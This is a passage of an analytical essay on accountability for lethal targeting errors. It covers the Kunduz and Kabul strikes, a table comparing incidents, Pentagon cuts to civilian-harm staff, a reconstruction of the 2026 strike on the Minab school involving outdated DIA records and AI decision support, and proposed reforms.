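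If Barakat's account is true, the software was right that there was a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside it. A developer who tested only whether Maven could find vehicles would count Barisha as a success.

### Kunduz, 2015

The inquiries that followed two well-documented strikes in Afghanistan show what happens when an error does come to light. Both dealt with problems that also occur with decision support, including missing records and a first impression that nobody corrected, though neither blamed a targeting algorithm.

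On the night of 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship set out to help Afghan and American special forces in the city of Kunduz. It took off 69 minutes early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list that showed the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital. In flight its electronic systems failed, so it could not send video or receive messages. The crew then believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved about eight miles away, which made their targeting equipment less accurate.

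The intended target was a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital, according to Courthouse News. When the crew entered its coordinates, their equipment pointed to an open field, so they looked for the nearest large building that matched the description relayed from the ground and found the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, the equipment pointed to the right building, but by then the crew trusted the description more than the coordinates.

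The crew's headquarters at Bagram could still have stopped the attack. One minute before firing, the crew gave it the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The headquarters had the no-strike list and the hospital's position, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched. The crew could also have held fire, but they didn't have that information.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF telephoned Bagram at 2:20 to say that its hospital was under attack. Officers took 17 minutes to understand what had happened, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. A faster response to the call could not have undone the first shell, but it might have saved some of the 42 people who died.

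CENTCOM (2016) published the results of the military's investigation the following April. CENTCOM's commander, General Joseph Votel, blamed a combination of human errors, process errors and equipment failures (CBS News). Associated Press' *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016) noted that one of the 16 people disciplined was a general, and that a reprimand or suspension can effectively end a military career. The military suspended one officer from command and sent him out of Afghanistan. Others received punishments ranging down to formal counselling, according to Bangor Daily News (2016).

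MSF called these measures "out of proportion" to the deaths and destruction. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the military's view that a war crime requires deliberate intent "flatly wrong". Some case law supports his view, since the Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient intent.

MSF also wanted an independent investigation, but the Pentagon refused, according to Eckel's *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime; 16 soldiers disciplined* (2016). The military therefore chose the investigators, judged their findings and decided the penalties. To its credit, it released much of a 726-page report, enough for outsiders to follow the chain of errors. The defence secretary, Ash Carter, ordered specific steps to prevent a repeat, according to JURIST's *US report* (2016).

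### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours, because intelligence had warned of another attack using such a car. Analysts interpreted the driver's stops as errands for Islamic State and the containers he loaded as explosives.

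The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers most likely held water. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, a drone fired a Hellfire missile. It killed Ahmadi and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

The waiting model assumes that someone will read the new evidence fairly. In Kabul, eight more hours of evidence made the analysts surer of a false belief. A reviewer who asks only whether the next image is consistent with a launcher may gain nothing by waiting.

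Within minutes of the strike, analysts reported that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours they had assessed that at least three children were dead, according to documents that The New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit. But three days after the strike General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after the newspaper had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from interviews and security-camera footage.

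Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November. He called it an honest mistake and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better information sharing and better checks for civilians before a strike.

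Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted the advice of two senior generals to punish nobody. Austin's spokesman attributed the strike to a breakdown in process rather than to negligence or misconduct.

Punishing no one may have been fair to each person involved. Investigators can learn more when people don't fear punishment for admitting a mistake, which is why airlines often treat honest errors leniently. But the flying public benefits from this leniency because accident investigators publish what they find. The Pentagon kept most of the Kabul review secret, so outsiders did not get a full explanation.

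### Who paid for the mistake

Two more incidents help show where blame goes. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. CIA staff had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency, but they worked out its position from a map and used databases that showed the embassy at its old address. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones attacked, one after another, three cars from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, killing seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its route with the Israeli military, but the attacking unit did not have the details. An officer thought he had seen a gunman with the convoy.

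| Incident | Deaths | Official finding | Sanctions | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 | Crew misread accurate data under stress | None; the defence secretary dropped a proposed letter of censure for one officer | $61.8 million to Iranian families |
| Chinese embassy, Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | CIA staff chose the wrong building, and checks failed to catch it | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six | $4.5 million to victims and $28 million for the building |
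| British Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Patriot misclassified the aircraft; US inquiry found that the crew followed the rules | None made public | None made public |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Patriot operators and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile | None made public | None made public |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | Human, process and equipment failures; breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict | Administrative action against 16 people, including a general | About $6,000 per death and $3,000 per injury; $5.7 million for rebuilding |
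| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Confirmation bias and poor communication; no breach of law | None | Offered; amount not made public |
| World Central Kitchen, Gaza, 2024 | 7 | Misidentification and breaches of procedure | Israel dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders | None made public |

No criminal conviction seems to have followed any of these incidents.

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the automated-system accidents she studied, blaming the nearest operator protected the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

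As far as the public record shows, the *Vincennes*'s crew, the Patriot operators and the people flying the drone over Kabul received no penalties, although Elish's pattern would predict the heaviest ones for them. In 1990 the Navy gave Captain Rogers a medal for his service in command of the *Vincennes*. In the Belgrade case, the people penalized had prepared the target and were not part of the bomber's crew. After the Gaza strike, Israel dismissed a major and a colonel from the brigade's staff, and those it reprimanded included the general in charge of its Southern Command. Kunduz fits Elish's pattern somewhat better, since many of those punished belonged to the special operations forces that carried out the strike, but a general was also punished.

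Elish's idea applies better to who is blamed in explanations than to who is punished. The official account of the *Vincennes* mostly blamed the sailors, but they weren't punished. It treated the awkward displays as something to improve, and the people who designed the equipment didn't have to defend their choices.

The other possible pattern is that nobody is blamed. Nobody was penalized in four of the seven cases, and such outcomes are probably more common than the table suggests, because it contains famous incidents. In 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. None of the records it received contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. Many of those reports may have been mistaken, and others may have involved lawful strikes, but it is hard to believe that every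 report was either mistaken or about a lawful strike.

Breaches of procedure explain the punishments in the table better than the number of deaths does. Nobody was reprimanded after the *Vincennes* killed 290 people, while the embassy bombing killed three and led to seven sanctions. In all three cases with sanctions, the inquiry found that people hadn't followed required procedures. In the Patriot and Kabul cases, the inquiries found honest mistakes or compliance with the rules. The *Vincennes* is harder to explain this way because, according to Samuel Cox, Rogers had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, yet he wasn't punished.

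Powerful advocates could also explain why some incidents led to penalties. China, MSF and World Central Kitchen could all keep an incident in the news. But so could Britain, and no penalties seem to have followed the loss of its Tornado. Seven cases are too few to settle the question.

If an inquiry judges people by whether they breached procedure, it is unlikely to find an officer like Baker at fault. He had no duty to open an image he couldn't see. The people who wrote his access rules probably broke no rule either. A force that relaxes its procedures can therefore expect its inquiries to find less misconduct, even if its strikes kill more civilians.

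Payments to victims' families follow no clear principle either. Under the 1996 settlement over Iran Air Flight 655, a family received $300,000 if the victim had earned a wage and $150,000 otherwise. A family of someone killed in the 2015 US strike on a hospital in Kunduz received about $6,000. Iran had taken its case to the International Court of Justice, whereas the Kunduz families received condolence payments, which the US military makes at its own discretion and without admitting liability.

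Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, write that the Pentagon often reported few or no condolence payments, even in years when it admitted harm and Congress had set aside millions. They also report that Britain awarded £32 million in more than 6,600 cases from Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of less than £5,000, and that the Netherlands apologised and offered compensation in 2026 for an air strike on a university building in Mosul ten years earlier.

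### The people who look for mistakes

The Kabul strike and the newspaper investigations led the Pentagon to adopt a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. The Pentagon hired about 166 people to carry it out. Military effectiveness alone was a good reason to hire them. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification accounted for half of all civilian harm in Afghanistan and that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell.

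The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. Several addressed weaknesses that the inquiries had exposed. "Red teams" would challenge the reasoning behind the choice of a target before an attack, to prevent mistaken identification. A shared database would hold reports of civilian harm in a standard form, so that commands could learn from each other's errors. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would supply expertise and lessons from past strikes.

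The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. It had not fully completed any of them by the end of September 2025, when the plan to improve accountability was due to finish. Some of the delay was not political. Fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people, and the steering committee didn't decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began.

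In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed to shrink or abolish the centre. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped paying for the red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to open that October. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre to exist.

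*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. The centre also began to develop an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Such a tool could help a small team get through more reports, but somebody would have to check its conclusions, and the centre now has far fewer people to do that.

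The inspector general warned that the department might not be following its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and that no plan to ensure compliance was needed. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" (The Intercept, 2026), and Just Security noted concerns about the inspector general's political independence.

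The cuts have not ended all reporting. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. Two strikes in Yemen caused more than 140 of the deaths (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn argue that dozens of victims are missing from the count (*2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, 2026). The count also excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

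It would be hard to prove that a particular strike went wrong because of the cuts. A full staff might have missed the same errors, and the programme was still unfinished when the Pentagon began to dismantle it. But Joint Staff and command officials, who would have had to work without it, told the inspector general that losing the staff and money increased the danger of civilian casualties and failed strikes. According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and the Pentagon may now restore part of it.

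In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database and the centre's nine remaining staff could have helped, but officials told Turse that the staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

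## The strike on the school in Minab, February 2026

The strike that the centre's staff may not investigate took place on Saturday 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Hormozgan province, during lessons. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American target records still listed the school as one of the base's buildings.

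Death counts differ, and the later ones are mostly lower. In March Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175. Iranian state media put the toll at 182, including 168 children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure as 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the 120 pupils, 73 were boys, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

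The American government has put very little on record. It announced an investigation in March. Airwars notes that by June the government had still not admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base. Almost everything the public knows about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The building's history is much better documented, because anyone can check it against satellite images.

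### A naval building becomes a school

The school building once belonged to the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were added. A sports field was also painted on the asphalt, and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. Reuters' *Visual Investigation* found that the school had a website and an entry in a local business listing, and that satellite images from the months before the strike showed playground markings.

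The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, was responsible for the target record. In 2019 one analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. This account comes from a Los Angeles Times story that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises.

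It is unclear how specific the note was. The Decoder's headline says that it identified a school, but the article mentions only changes at the site. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) describes a concern about whether the military label was accurate. Either way, the analyst knew something that everyone later in the chain did not, but apparently had no way to get it into the record. Kaine asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns, which suggests that he couldn't find one.

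The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in the system. A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary, which Woodcock and Dorsey cite, that the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that many records went much longer without review, and that analysts regularly warned their seniors about this, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

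According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the school building several times without updating the database, and Kaine writes that it "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A record that several people have revalidated looks reliable even if each of them only reread the entry, whereas a neglected record at least looks old.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence and the separate entrance had been visible from above for roughly three years, so the picture's age can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer who compared the picture with an earlier one could have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base, as the analyst apparently did that same year.

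When Bloomberg asked the DIA about these flaws, a spokesperson didn't address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

### The warnings before the war

Central Command built a strike list from the DIA's data. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams relayed in July. Two of the sources said commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

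This is the most serious allegation about Minab, and it rests on people who cannot be questioned about it. As CNN described them, the warnings were about old files in general, not this building in particular. But a commander with a list of 1,000 targets based on old files can hardly have expected all of them to be right. If only one in 100 had become civilian, the list would have contained ten civilian sites.

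Checking the targets would not have taken long. At an hour per target, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts could have gone through 1,000 targets in just over four days. At two minutes each, which is enough to look at a public map, they would have needed less than two hours. A map search would miss any civilian site that isn't online, but this school was online. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began, and commanders could have postponed striking any target they hadn't re-vetted, including the base in Minab, which could not move.

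The usual procedure included other points at which someone could have checked the target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the base was a "deliberate" target, a type that staff select well in advance. Reviewers normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this step.

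Military lawyers also review target lists, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would not have found the mistake. Five reviewers who all read the same record would miss an error in it for the same reason.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said one might still fail to do so because targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

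### What Maven did

Klare reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" could mean that the software found a new target or moved an existing one up Central Command's list. The second is much more likely for Minab, because the base had been on file for years.

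Nobody has published what Maven did with this file, if anything. Early suspicion fell on Claude, partly because of Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon. Defense One objected that Claude was only one component of a larger system. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). A supplier can't correct its model if it doesn't know whether the model was involved.

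Maven may also have helped check the target. When DIA data is old, officers are supposed to consult images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the military's satellite pictures. That agency uses Maven to highlight places for its analysts to look at, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), and investigators were examining its role. A program that highlights military vehicles might highlight nothing in a school playground. An officer could have taken the lack of an alert as confirmation of the target, an error of omission.

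The software could probably have detected the mistake if someone had requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Albergotti reports that reviewers can request one when they notice an anomaly. But reviewers working from the old file had little reason to suspect a problem, and it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

### The approval and the missiles

Central Command says that people make the decisions. Particle News summarises Admiral Cooper as saying that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike.

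No public evidence contradicts this, but an inquiry would also need to know who approved the target, what the file contained and how long that officer had to read it. The Pentagon hasn't disclosed any of these. Cooper, as the commander of the force, is almost certainly formally accountable. The officer who approved the target was in much the same position as Major Baker if he saw only the DIA's label and a recent revalidation, but not if he was one of the officers who had received the warnings.

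The timing of the attack is uncertain. According to Amnesty International (2026), American officials said that the first strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said that the school was hit an hour later. A Minab resident who had spoken to four people with direct knowledge told Amnesty that staff began calling parents around 10 a.m.

Just Security gives a different account, in which three missiles struck. After the first, the principal moved the children into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room. In this version, someone watching the site might have had time to stop the later missiles. If staff instead called parents because the war had started, the strikes on the school could have come close together.

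Sources also disagree about the number of missiles. Airwars counts at least two at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school and nearby buildings. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were accurate and guided and had not gone astray. Munitions experts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries fighting, only the United States is known to use Tomahawks.

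The sailors who launch a Tomahawk never see its target and work from mission data prepared by others. Newer versions can receive new instructions in flight, so someone could in principle have diverted a later missile. Just Security asks whether officers knew the result of the first strike before releasing the others, or whether all three followed a plan that nobody reassessed. The government has not publicly answered that question.

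### Knowledge, power and time

The table applies the test of operational accountability to the people in the chain, using the accounts published so far.

| Who | What they knew or could have known | What they could have stopped | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst who wrote the 2019 note | Saw that the site had changed | Apparently could not correct the record | Years |
| DIA staff who kept and revalidated the record | Could have seen the fence and the playground | Could have corrected the label | Years |
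| Central Command's targeting staff and lawyers | Could have asked for a current image | Could have held the target or advised against it | At least a day or two, if they followed normal practice |
| Commanders who received the warnings | Knew that files were old, but not which were wrong | Could have delayed or shortened the list | Enough to put off unchecked targets |
| The crew who launched the missiles | Had the mission data | Could have refused, but had no visible reason to | Little |

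If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who received the warnings come closest to full operational accountability. Unlike Baker, they had a reason to look again and were senior enough to act on it.

The DIA's staff had more time and could have seen more, but their failure was spread over a decade and an unknown number of people. An official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". That is probably true, and it makes it harder to hold any one person to account, but it doesn't reduce the responsibility of anyone who could have stopped the strike in February.

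### Four explanations

The earliest detailed explanation was that people, not AI, made the mistake. Former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti in March that human analysts had built the target list over many years and missed both the changes in the images and the public information about the school. On this view, AI would have been unlikely to make that error because it can compare far more images and documents than people can. The military's preliminary inquiry apparently reached a similar view. Völkerrechtsblog quotes a New York Times description of the mistake as a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime".

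The record supports much of this. The label was wrong before Maven became a targeting system, and the CIA's 1999 error over the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that old data can lead forces to bomb the wrong building without any machine learning. But the argument that AI could have caught the mistake depends on staff using it that way, and the school stayed on the target list even though American forces had Maven.

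By September a different account had emerged from the unreleased Pentagon review. According to IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026), officials involved in the review listed these failures: outdated intelligence, shortened target reviews, weakened safeguards for civilians and too much reliance on Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

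Both statements could be true. A program can work as designed while officers trust it to do something else, such as confirm that a building is still military. The published accounts don't explain what the over-reliance consisted of, and the evidence for it won't be available until the review is public. Officers may have assumed that any target on Maven's map had passed a check, or they may have accepted its ranking without opening the file.

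Crootof wrote in April that it was a mistake to argue about whether AI was involved. She blamed a deeply flawed process for choosing targets and an institution that had lost interest in preventing mistakes. In her view, this was exactly the kind of error that the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme was meant to prevent. The September account of weakened safeguards fits her argument.

But the cuts can't explain everything. The analyst wrote the note in 2019 and the auditors reported in 2020, both before the programme existed. The programme then ran for more than two years without anyone correcting the school's record. A full staff might have had a better chance of getting commanders to take the warnings seriously, but that doesn't establish that the cuts caused the strike.

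Woodcock and Dorsey argued in July that AI turned old, faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and on a larger scale, with fewer chances for anyone to check it, though AI didn't necessarily create the error. Natali Gbele warns on Völkerrechtsblog that calling the mistake "human error" can hide how software shaped what the humans saw. Just Security adds that Maven may have given the old label a false look of analytical confidence.

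Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for why so many old files led to strikes on the same day. But it is harder to show that this school would not have been hit without Maven, because a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would probably have been on a first-day list anyway. And if commanders passed over the warnings for expediency, the haste was their choice, however much the software encouraged it.

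The four explanations agree on most of the facts. The main open question is whether somebody relied on Maven's output for this target instead of checking it. The system's logs could probably show who opened the target's file, which images it contained and how long they looked at it. Woodcock and Dorsey are right about how the error got through if nobody opened the file, but the March account is closer to the truth if several people opened it and saw a seven-year-old picture showing a fence.

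### Breach, negligence or crime

Lawyers have mostly agreed that the United States broke the law of armed conflict, but they disagree about whether anyone committed a crime. According to Just Security's analysis, written early in the inquiry, it is hard to see how using years-old data on a fixed building could satisfy the duty to verify when public images showed the building's new use. Gbele cites the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that if journalists could identify the school from open sources, the military could have too. That seems enough to answer any claim that checking wasn't feasible.

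According to Just Security, a war crime was unlikely because nobody in the chain appeared to know that the building was a school, and dereliction of duty under American military law was a more realistic charge. But that charge requires a failure by a particular person, and it applies only to people in uniform, which leaves out the DIA's civilian staff.

Later reports of the 2019 note and the bypassed warnings weaken the case for an honest mistake. Just Security had doubted that commanders could be liable for their subordinates' acts without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the wrong label. If CNN is right, commanders did get a warning, though a general one. That is still better evidence of recklessness than anything public in March.

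According to Crust News, a small outlet openly hostile to the Trump administration, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found in September "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission described the school as "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that it did not consider the report credible.

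"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission's wording about negligence suggests recklessness, which probably would not be enough for the ICC. The court is unlikely to hear the case anyway, since neither Iran nor the United States has joined it. American military courts are therefore the most likely place for a prosecution, which would depend on evidence that the Pentagon controls.

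### The withheld report

The military knew early that it had probably hit the school. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. After a strike, staff carry out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they finished the first two within a week, and that these pointed to American responsibility.

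President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in March and suggested that it might have Tomahawks. Reuters noted that no official offered evidence for this. By June he was saying that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose.

An unnamed general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation and submitted a report to Central Command in April. Central Command kept the report, and an official told CNN that the command needed to examine further what had happened. The organisation whose target list was under investigation therefore also controlled when others could learn what had gone wrong with the list. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex and that he would publish the findings when it was finished.

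In the third stage of a damage assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant images and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage for Minab. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. One said leaders were in "damage control" and feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job.

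Another official gave CNN a better reason, saying that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and had to exclude any agency involved in the strike. The DIA had supplied the wrong label, so it was a poor choice to judge the consequences. That is a good reason not to let the DIA run the inquiry, but a weaker reason not to ask its analysts to study the images, which CNN's sources said they could have done while the inquiry was under way.

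The secrecy also made it harder for other commanders to avoid the same mistake. Central Command restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers while these commanders were still striking targets in Iran. If their target lists contained files as old as the one on Minab, they needed to know how the mistake had happened.

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked about the strike. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to the defence secretary about the use of AI and a possible war-crimes investigation. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith told Cooper that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly. Earlier cases support his claim, since the Pentagon admitted its error in Kabul after 19 days and published the Kunduz investigation within seven months. In July, lawmakers again demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon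 release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account.

When Trump was asked that month whether he would release the report, he said he would have to speak to the generals and added, "I don’t think there can be a conclusive report." Kaine gave the Pentagon until 14 August to answer seven questions, including who still had to approve the report and by what criteria. No answer seems to have become public. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that mentions the school.

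Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Crust News's summary of a Bloomberg story, the report had been almost finished for months. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. The Pentagon does not seem to have released them since, and it has announced no punishments.

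Iran's government has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026). State immunity will be a serious obstacle in those courts. Families and survivors also described the attack at a first civil hearing in Tehran, according to Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026). The Tehran court has no practical way to make the officers who approved the target answer its questions.

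## Measures that could restore control to the people who answer

The people who might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab lacked different things. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 apparently had no power to correct the record, and nothing forced the commanders to act on the warnings they reportedly received. Reforms can restore knowledge, time or the power to stop a strike, or add consequences afterwards, but few do more than one of these. A date on the satellite image would have shown Major Baker how old it was, but he would still have needed a few minutes to act on that information.

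### Tests before purchase

The cheapest time for an armed force to discover that its approvers can't see dates is before it buys the software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) asked whether Pentagon rules would require anyone to check for this. They invented a program that combines images, radar and intercepts to recommend targets to a human. They took it and an ordinary flight-planning program through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software.

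The rules and guidance gave explicit direction on how to test the targeting model, but only partial direction on its training data, tracing each release back to its components, later updates and human oversight. The Pentagon has many principles about override and accountability, but the pathway doesn't require a document explaining how a person will supervise the system or a review at which someone must show that this supervision works, so a program with a screen like Baker's could pass. The same rules were good enough for the flight planner because its users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather.

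Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with its own required documents and reviews. The study covers written rules for a hypothetical program, and one analyst made all the judgements. Maven's buyers may have done more than the rules require.

An oversight review could test serving officers by having them work through realistic files at a wartime pace, including 60 with planted errors. If they caught 48 of the errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 68 and 88 per cent. The force could decide beforehand what rate it would accept. Programme offices would probably object to the delay, since the Pentagon created the pathway to deliver software faster. But without such a test, an armed force has little idea whether its human check works.

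Someone also has to sign for the result. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy introduced a certification that required documented proof that the parts keeping a submarine watertight met their specifications. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and had not completed the certification.

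A certificate for targeting software could list the sensors, terrain and types of target on which the software had passed testing, and expire when the model changed. The officer who signs it would need the power to withhold it. Without that power, the officer would be in Baker's position, but signing for a whole system instead of a single target.

Training is harder to provide at Maven's scale. One day of training for each of the more than 100,000 users Harper reports would take about 450 person-years. Most of them never approve a strike, so a force could start by training those who do. The experiments with students suggest that a lecture on automation bias isn't enough, because it didn't help the students notice what the software had missed. Practice on planted errors, with the answers revealed afterwards, seems more promising. Officers would need to repeat this practice whenever an update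 changed the mistakes the model makes.

### Restrictions set by the supplier

Suppliers can also limit how their software is used. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as mainly about limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those limits would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a human approved it.

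The dispute also showed how little a supplier can enforce, since a customer who dislikes its limits can find another supplier. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reported that Maven still relied on Claude at the start of the war, despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. As of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off the company's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

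Crootof calls private companies a "structurally insufficient" check. Contractors want the next contract and have legal protection from the costs of defects, so they have little reason to play down what their products can do. Anthropic warned that its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and Crootof takes the warning seriously because it went against the company's commercial interest. But she thinks the Pentagon's response will deter other companies from giving such warnings.

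Wei and Shu have the opposite worry, that a company's rules might decide what a state's forces can do. A supplier could change its model, refuse certain requests or withdraw the service during a war. They want the state to own the rules and logs, keep final approval, and treat each model as replaceable. Their design is conceptual, and nobody seems to have tested it in a headquarters.

Both criticisms concern the government's role. It makes sense for the state to set the limits, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. However, if models are easy to replace, suppliers lose what leverage they had, and someone else has to notice unsafe uses. Lugo and Davis warn of another risk, that programme offices may treat a material change of model as a routine update and skip the checks it needs. A new model may confuse drilling rigs with launchers even if the old one didn't.

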